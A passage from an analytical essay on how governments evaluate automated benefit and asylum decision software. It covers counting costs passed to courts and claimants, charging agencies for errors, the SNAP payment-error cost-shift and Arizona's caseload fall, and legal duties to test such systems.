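A wrongful denial could set off an almost endless chain of costs. A claimant misses her rent, her landlord falls behind on a loan, and the bank's staff spend time on both of them. Analysts face the same problem in life-cycle assessment, a method of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Making a bottle requires a factory, building the factory requires steel, and producing the steel requires more machines.

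ISO 14044, the international standard for life-cycle assessment, allows analysts to leave out a stage only if doing so doesn't significantly change the study's conclusions, and they must explain the omission. Weight alone is a poor guide to what they can drop, because a few grams of a toxic ingredient can matter more than a kilogram of sand. Similarly, something that happens to very few people can cost the public enough to matter.

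For an evaluation of software, let D be the net saving so far, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the highest plausible values of the missing costs. The evaluator can stop if

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ < D

The missing costs have to go into this test together, because several small ones can add up to a large one. If the evaluation shows a loss so far, the same test applies to missing benefits. Costs that would be the same with or without the software can stay out, however large they are.

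In the worked case, D is £1.2 million if withheld benefits don't count, or £400 for each of the 3,000 extra wrongful denials. Suppose each denial causes at most three phone calls at £10, ten hours of the claimant's time at £15 and two doctor's letters at £20. These come to at most £220, so the evaluator needn't measure them precisely. But suppose one wrongful denial in 50 also leads to an eviction that costs £10,000. That adds an average of £200 per denial, for a total of up to £420, which could exceed the saving. The evaluator should therefore focus on finding out how often evictions happen.

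Evaluators can use the asylum figures in the same way to decide where to direct their effort. A 10 per cent error in the £3.4 billion cost of accommodation and support would amount to £340 million, more than three times the cost of appeals. The number of weeks people spend in accommodation could easily affect a decision about casework software, while the £2.1 million the Home Office lost on cancelled removal flights is unlikely to.

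### Expense, bias and the human baseline

The Green Book tells evaluators to keep their effort in proportion to the size and risk of the proposal, and to concentrate on the costs most likely to separate one option from another. In the worked case, the most useful extra evidence is a re-decision audit to check the 9 per cent error rate. If the agency already knows that its staff wrongly deny 6 per cent, the audit would need about 800 claims to tell 9 per cent from the 11 per cent at which the saving disappears. At £250 a claim, that would cost £200,000. If withheld benefits count, the break-even rate falls to 7.7 per cent, and the audit would need about 1,800 claims and cost £450,000. Both sums are well below the £1.2 million or £2.4 million a year that depends on the result.

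A council that handles 1,000 claims a year could save at most £30,000 with the same software, so it shouldn't spend £200,000 on an audit. It could borrow error rates from a larger agency, calculate the switching value and check a few dozen refusals. If it found far more errors than the switching value allows, it would not need a precise estimate.

A more serious objection is that people can draw the boundary to suit their conclusion. A software company could advertise the £3.0 million saving and a campaigner the £2.4 million loss, using the same data. A narrow evaluation is open to the same objection, because somebody chose to stop at the agency's own budget. The best protection is to publish the boundary, the prices and the follow-up period before anyone sees the results, and then to show each running total, as in the first table. Similarly, the National Audit Office recommended that the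 government normally publish an evaluation plan for asylum reforms and an assessment of their costs and benefits across the whole system. Evaluators should also demand equally good evidence for costs and for benefits. If they include a possible rise in evictions, they should also include the hours that automatic renewals save.

The comparison in the worked case counts staff errors as well as the software's. Staff errors cost £10.8 million a year when withheld benefits are included, and the comparison includes all of it. Supporters of automation sometimes argue that wide evaluations hold software to a standard that people fail, which would be a fair complaint if the evaluation ignored staff errors. If an audit found that staff wrongly denied 12 per cent of claims instead of 6, the software would save £8.4 million a year. An agency that believes its software is more accurate than its staff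 therefore has good reason to want both audited in the same way.

An agency can also usually combine software with staff checks. Suppose the software refuses 30,000 claims and the agency pays staff £30 to check each refusal before it takes effect, or £0.9 million in total. If they catch 3,000 of the 9,000 wrongful denials, the error rate falls to 6 per cent, the same as for staff working alone. The agency then saves £2.1 million a year, whether or not withheld benefits count, because no more people lose them than when staff work alone. Even if the staff caught only 1,500 errors, the checks would pay for themselves in avoided appeals. To catch that many, they would probably need to phone claimants or ask for missing documents, not just reread the file.

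## Who can make an agency count the costs it passes on?

An agency that ran the evaluation in the last section might find that its £3.0 million saving was a £2.4 million loss once it counted everybody's costs. Much of that loss would fall on claimants and other public bodies, so the agency has little reason to look for it. A government can make the agency estimate such costs before it acts, charge it for its errors, or forbid it to use a system it has not tested.

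### Estimating the courts' costs in advance

UK departments must complete a Justice Impact Test for any new policy that might affect courts, tribunals, legal aid or prisons. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Impact Test* (2018), policy staff ask whether their proposal will change the number of cases or the way the justice system handles them. If so, they send the ministry an estimate of the change, ideally before seeking clearance from a Cabinet committee. The department behind the policy is presumed to pay any extra cost, a rule known in Whitehall as "polluter pays".

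In the worked case from the last section, the software led to 1,200 more successful appeals a year. If the tribunal's share of each appeal is £1,000, the agency would owe the Ministry of Justice £1.2 million. It would also spend £0.6 million on its own side of the appeals. Together, these costs would reduce its original £3.0 million saving to £1.2 million. The agency would still buy the software, because the test covers only the justice system and leaves out the £3.6 million that wrongly refused people lose by not appealing.

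The agency might never fill in the form, because the test applies to new policy proposals and an agency that replaces staff with software may not think it has changed its policy. The guidance does not mention automated decisions. A related procedure has the same gap. Since July 2013, a department that creates a new right of appeal has had to forecast the number of appeals and agree funding for them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Annual Administrative Justice and Tribunals Performance Report, 2013-2014* (2014). But software usually adds appeals under an existing right.

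An estimate made in advance is also only as accurate as the agency's expectations. HMRC expected its child benefit checks to burden very few families, and an agency that expects its software to perform as well as its staff will forecast no extra appeals. The guidance includes no step for comparing the forecast with what happened. That comparison would take little work, since the tribunal already counts its cases, and it would give departments a reason to forecast honestly.

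There is little sign that the justice impact test prevented the asylum backlog from moving to the courts. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice impact test* page, last updated in 2021, describes the test as mandatory, yet in 2023 MPs could not get a timely estimate of how faster asylum decisions would affect the courts. The Home Office may have given the Ministry of Justice a private estimate, but Parliament could not use it.

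English councils have a similar protection called the new burdens doctrine, under which a department is supposed to fund any extra costs its policies create for them. Somebody has to know those costs for this to work, but councils could not calculate what they spent on each asylum seeker. In the US, court officials prepare judicial impact statements, which estimate how a proposed law would change the courts' workload. An agency can usually buy software without a new law, so these statements would rarely cover the purchase.

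The Law Council of Australia has called for a justice impact test there too. Its president, Tania Wolff, told Lawyers Weekly that "new government program settings" can increase demand on courts just as legislation can. A test that covered program settings as well as legislation would be much more likely to apply to a scheme like Robodebt, which began without the change in the law that officials had said it needed.

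### Charging departments for lost appeals

Charging an agency for each appeal it loses requires no forecast. In *Right First Time* (2011), the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, which advised the UK government on appeals, proposed that departments help fund tribunals according to how many appeals they lose.

The benefits department had little to fear from losing an appeal, because tribunals could not order it to pay costs, however unreasonably it behaved (Royston, 2012, *Making the polluter pay*). Benefit appeals produced about 265,000 final hearings in a year, four times as many as all non-family civil cases in the county courts of England and Wales.

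The government moved towards charging the people who appealed. It had introduced fees for immigration appeals in December 2011, which raised around £10 million in 2012–13, and it added fees for employment claims in July 2013. It abolished the Council the following month, saying the Ministry of Justice could do the same work. The Supreme Court struck down the employment fees in 2017 because they were keeping people from bringing claims. Benefit appeals remained free, but claimants had to go through mandatory reconsideration first.

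The Ministry of Justice and the benefits department tried a cheaper way to learn from lost appeals. From June 2013, tribunals at four sites wrote a short explanation of each decision on a sickness benefit, and the department received a copy. The ministry reported that the explanations revealed weaknesses in the department's decision-making and handling of appeals, and extended the scheme to every site. A charge would have given the department more reason to correct these weaknesses, but the department would still have needed the explanations to identify them.

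Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, people who win a court case against a US federal agency can often recover their lawyers' fees from its budget, unless the agency's position was "substantially justified". The law covers the veterans' court, but that court still sent back most of the cases that reached it. The fees did not solve the problem, though the Board's decisions might have been even worse without them. They also give agencies little incentive to get first decisions right, because so few people take their cases to court.

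### Does a charge reward agencies for discouraging appeals?

The obvious objection to charging for lost appeals is that an agency can cut its bill by making it harder to appeal. The agency from the earlier sections lost 600 appeals, so at £1,500 for each defeat it would owe £900,000. The table shows its bill in the two cases compared earlier, in which it either halves its errors or sends a confusing letter that halves the number of wrongly refused people who appeal:

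| | Before | Better decisions | Confusing letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 2,400 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Lost appeals | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Bill at £1,500 per lost appeal | £900,000 | £450,000 | £450,000 |
| Bill at £375 per wrongful denial found by audit | £900,000 | £450,000 | £900,000 |

The objection is right about a charge based on appeals alone. An agency saves the same amount whether it prevents appeals by making better decisions or by sending a worse letter, and the letter costs almost nothing to write. This can happen without officials intending it, if they notice that a new form has reduced the bill and decide to keep it.

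The last row uses a re-decision audit, which includes people who never appealed, so the agency can no longer save money by confusing them. But the bill then depends partly on which cases happen to be sampled. With a sample of 400 unappealed refusals, the estimated error rate could easily be 3.5 percentage points too high or too low, which would raise or lower the bill by about £130,000. Averaging several years of audits would reduce these swings.

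The auditors would also have to check approved claims, because if the agency pays only for wrongful denials, its cheapest response is to approve doubtful claims. The US has now introduced a very large charge based on audits, but it leaves out wrongful denials instead.

### A charge that leaves out people who get nothing

SNAP, the American food aid programme, paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in the 2025 fiscal year. States decide who qualifies, but the federal government has always paid for all the benefits. When a state overpaid somebody, the federal government bore the cost, so overpayments were a spillover cost for the states. A law passed in July 2025 is meant to correct this by making states pay a share of benefits if they make too many mistakes.

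The share depends on the payment error rate, which is

(overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

States calculate their error rates by auditing a random sample of households that receive SNAP, and federal officials recheck some of the cases. A state with a rate below 6 per cent will pay nothing. Above that, its share rises in steps to 15 per cent of all benefits once the rate reaches 10 per cent. The first payments are for the year starting in October 2027, and a state can base them on its error rate for either 2025 or 2026. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62 per cent, according to USDA (2026), the department that runs the programme. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that only nine states were below 6 per cent.

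The audit includes only households that receive benefits. If a state wrongly refuses a family, the family gets nothing and is not in the sample. Suppose a state pays $300 a month to each of 1,000 households. For 900 of them it has good records, and its payments to them contain $15,000 of errors. The other 100 have irregular work, and 40 of those do not qualify, so the state wrongly pays them $12,000. Its error rate is

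(15,000 + 12,000) ÷ 300,000 = 9 per cent

At that rate the state would owe 10 per cent of its benefits, or $30,000 a month. Now suppose it demands documents that none of the 100 households can produce, and ends their benefits:

15,000 ÷ 270,000 = 5.6 per cent

The state now owes nothing. It has stopped $12,000 a month in wrongful payments but has also taken $18,000 a month from 60 families who were entitled to the money.

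In *Paying for Payment Errors*, a paper from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Corinth (2026) argues, however, that states don't gain by removing just anybody. Enrolling a household lowers a state's error rate if the expected error, as a share of that household's benefit, is smaller than the state's current rate. A state therefore has reason to keep a retired couple with a fixed pension, and to seek out very poor families who clearly qualify for large payments. The risk falls on eligible people whose circumstances are hard to prove, such as a cleaner whose hours change every week.

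The formula also gives states an incentive to overpay slightly. Auditors ignore errors of $58 a month or less for eligible households, but the extra money still increases the total benefits in the denominator. A state would get its lowest possible error rate by paying every eligible household $58 a month too much. Doing this deliberately would be illegal, but Corinth suggests removing the incentive by dividing by the benefits people were owed instead of the benefits they received.

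That change would not bring back the missing families. To do that, the government would also have to add wrongly refused benefits to the errors. In the example, if over- and underpayments to the 900 households roughly balance, people are owed $288,000 a month, and the rates become:

before the new demand for documents: (15,000 + 12,000) ÷ 288,000 = 9.4 per cent

after it: (15,000 + 18,000) ÷ 288,000 = 11.5 per cent

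The state's rate would now rise when it removed the 100 households, and so would its bill.

### The measure of wrongful denials that carries no charge

The US government already audits a sample of SNAP refusals and terminations, and publishes the result as the case and procedural error rate. In 2023 the rate was 44.5 per cent. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as states having handled nearly half of denials improperly or without adequate notice.

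The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 2023 figure. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17 per cent of cases, and in another 2 per cent there was too little information to tell. Most of the other errors concerned procedures, timing and notices. In 7 per cent of cases, for example, the state never sent the household a notice. These faults can make a decision harder to challenge, but they are not wrongful denials, so the 2023 figure does not mean that nearly half of the people refused were entitled to food aid.

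FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, blurs this distinction when it concludes that the 14 states with rates above 50 per cent in 2024 had wrongly denied or cut off more than half of eligible people. The rate doesn't show this, because it counts faulty notices as errors and is a share of refusals and terminations, not of everyone who was eligible.

FRAC also points out that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state can refuse her for failing to complete it, and auditors will count the refusal as correct. The 17 per cent rate could therefore understate how many eligible people are turned away.

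States once had a financial reason to keep this rate down, because the federal government paid bonuses for good performance, including few wrongful denials. Congress ended the bonuses in 2018. A state with a worse rate than the national average still has to write a plan to improve, whereas payment errors could cost a state like Arizona hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What happened to food aid in 2026

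States began reacting to the charge long before the first payment was due. The number of SNAP recipients in Arizona fell from about 925,000 in January 2025 to 435,196 in April 2026, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. No other state lost nearly as large a share of its recipients.

Michael Wisehart, the head of Arizona's benefits agency, has partly explained the fall. He said that pressure to reduce the error rate had led the agency to demand more documents and to stop accepting people's own word on things such as their income. KJZZ's *Arizona's food stamp 'error rate' worsened, putting federal funding at risk* (2026) reports that this led to more refusals. When a state politician asked whether the fall showed that Arizona had more fraud than other states, Wisehart replied that Arizona had simply changed its screening faster, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

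Some of the people refused seem to have been eligible. A mother of two told ProPublica that she had phoned for weeks to get an interview, then queued at an office before sunrise and learned that it did not hold interviews in person. If Arizona refused her for missing the interview, the refusal would not count as a mistake in either error rate. Arizona's case and procedural error rate in 2024, before these events, was 28.85 per cent, well below the national average, according to the federal table *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

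The charge can't explain the whole fall. The same law extended work requirements to more people. Arizona had also cut its eligibility staff from 1,370 to 880 in the year to July 2025, after temporary federal money ran out. At one point 18,000 of about 54,000 applications were taking more than 30 days, according to another Arizona Capitol Times (2026) article. An agency that demands more documents and has a third fewer people to read them will probably turn away eligible families, whatever its motive. Nobody has reviewed a random sample of the closed cases again, so we don't know how many eligible families Arizona turned away.

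Arizona does not yet know whether the stricter checks have reduced its error rate either. The rate rose from 8.8 to 10.8 per cent in 2025, but that year ended in September, before most of the changes could have much effect. The 2026 figure is due in June 2027. If it is below 6 per cent, the state will avoid a charge that Corinth estimates at up to $293 million a year.

Corinth also tested whether the charge was behind the national fall in SNAP cases, which was 9.9 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The law gives some states a stronger incentive than others. A state with an error rate between 6 and 13.33 per cent could save money in two separate years by reducing it in 2026. A state above 13.33 per cent can delay paying anything, an exception reportedly added to win the support of Alaska's senators, so it has little reason to reduce its rate that year. If the charge were driving people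 off SNAP, the first group should have lost more cases:

| Error rate in 2024 | States (including Washington, DC) | Average change in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 8 | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | 33 | −10.3% (−9.0% without Arizona) |
| Above 13.33% | 10 | −7.2% |

The differences are in the expected direction but small, and Corinth found no significant relationship. This is useful evidence against the idea that states cut their rolls in proportion to what they stand to lose, but weaker evidence that the charge had no effect. With only eight and ten states in the comparison groups, a difference of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance. States in the other groups also had reasons to tighten their checks, since the exception is temporary and a state just below 6 per cent will want to stay there. Corinth acknowledges that his method can't detect an effect that all states share.

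A separate AEI article supporting the charge acknowledges that states have tightened their eligibility checks in response, but urges Congress not to weaken the charge or change the formula. States did need a reason to care about overpayments, which made up about four-fifths of Arizona's error rate in 2025, but the government could charge them for both overpayments and wrongful denials.

Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that states' shares will also change considerably from year to year through chance alone. The steps in the charge make this worse. Nebraska will pay nothing in the first year because its rate for 2025 was 5.9 per cent, but if the sample had included a few different households, it could have had to pay 5 per cent of its benefits. A charge that rose gradually with the error rate would reduce the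 cost of such accidents. Congress has considered delaying the charge, according to Fortune (2026).

More automation could strengthen an agency's incentive to remove people from benefits. A bill in the Arizona Legislature proposed reviewing a SNAP case whenever outside data suggested that the household's circumstances had changed, and paired these reviews with a target for reducing the payment error rate. Data matching could find real overpayments cheaply, but if a false match led the agency to end an eligible family's benefits, the mistake would not count against the agency under that target.

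### Evaluation as a constitutional duty

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies may already have a legal duty to evaluate their systems. The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process of law, and since 1970 the Supreme Court has treated welfare benefits as a kind of property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who lost his disability benefit without a prior hearing, the court set out what judges should weigh when they decide how much protection a person is due:

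- the private interest at stake, such as the income the person could lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

This is close to Posner's rule about the cost of errors and the cost of procedure. In the first section's example, an extra check cost £500 for each wrongful denial it prevented. A judge could reasonably require that check if a wrongful denial usually cost somebody £5,000, and reject it if the loss was £50. But the judge can't make this comparison without the figure of 40.

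Ho and colleagues base their argument on that missing figure. If an agency adopts software without testing it, nobody knows the risk of a wrong decision or the value of an extra safeguard, so nobody can apply the *Mathews* test properly. They conclude that using untested software to grant or end benefits is probably unconstitutional. They also argue that, because the agency has ignored an important part of the problem, its action may be "arbitrary and capricious", which is a separate ground for American courts to overturn it.

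Courts have only partly made agencies count the costs they pass on. In the Bauserman case, Ho and colleagues report, a Michigan court found that the unemployment agency's use of untested automated decisions had violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process. But the rulings they discuss do not establish a general duty to evaluate systems, and courts usually apply *Mathews* to the procedure one person received. In a separate federal lawsuit over the same software, the judges would not let the claimants sue as a group because their situations differed too much, so only four people remained in the case. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were immune because they had not broken clearly established law. The case depended largely on the wording of notices, and the court did not have to decide whether Michigan should have tested the software.

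A Missouri case came closer to what Ho and colleagues want, although it involved no new software. The state had denied food aid to people who missed interviews that its understaffed offices made almost impossible to arrange. The judge ordered monitoring of how well the state answered calls and offered interviews. The order addressed the kind of denial that the SNAP error rates miss. The case also shows that a court can hold a slow human system to the same standard as an automated one.

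A duty to evaluate would not automatically make an agency count everyone's costs, because it could give a court its error rates without working out what those errors cost a tribunal or a charity. Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure more than accuracy, including people's satisfaction with the service, and they don't think every system needs a randomised trial. Their argument is strongest for benefits people already receive, where the property interest is clearest.

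Some governments have written similar duties into rules for AI. In memo M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave US federal agencies until April 2026 to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, and offer people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memo does not bind the states, which run SNAP and unemployment insurance. Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to publish an impact assessment of automated decision systems and to tell people how to challenge a decision.

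The EU's AI Act classes many systems used to decide benefit and asylum claims as high-risk, and requires public bodies to assess their effect on fundamental rights before using them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The American, Canadian and European rules focus on harm to the people a system affects, and none requires an agency to calculate what extra appeals would cost the courts.

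### The budget office that asked for more testing

The best example of an enforced evaluation is the testing of the US tax authority's phone lines. In the 1970s, Congress's auditors began phoning the authority, the IRS, with test questions and recording whether anybody answered, how long it took and whether the answer was right. In the first audit, about 87 per cent of the answers were right. The IRS objected to the auditors' choice of questions and in 1988 set up its own programme of test calls, which the auditors then checked. The programme still runs, and in 2023 it found that 90.4 per cent of answers about tax law were correct.

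In 1989 the IRS tried out software that guided staff through the questions to ask each caller. Early results suggested a 21 per cent improvement in accuracy. But the auditors found that the IRS had not checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all. OMB then refused to pay for more of the experiment until the IRS had tested the software further.

The IRS needed the money, so it could not ignore this as easily as DHS ignored its defeats over Robodebt. A finance ministry could use the same power to demand wider evaluations. It could withhold funds for a full launch until an agency had followed its pilot cases through to the end of their appeals. The ministry has a reason to ask for this because it pays for both the agency and the tribunal. It has less reason to ask about the people who never appeal, because their losses reduce its spending.
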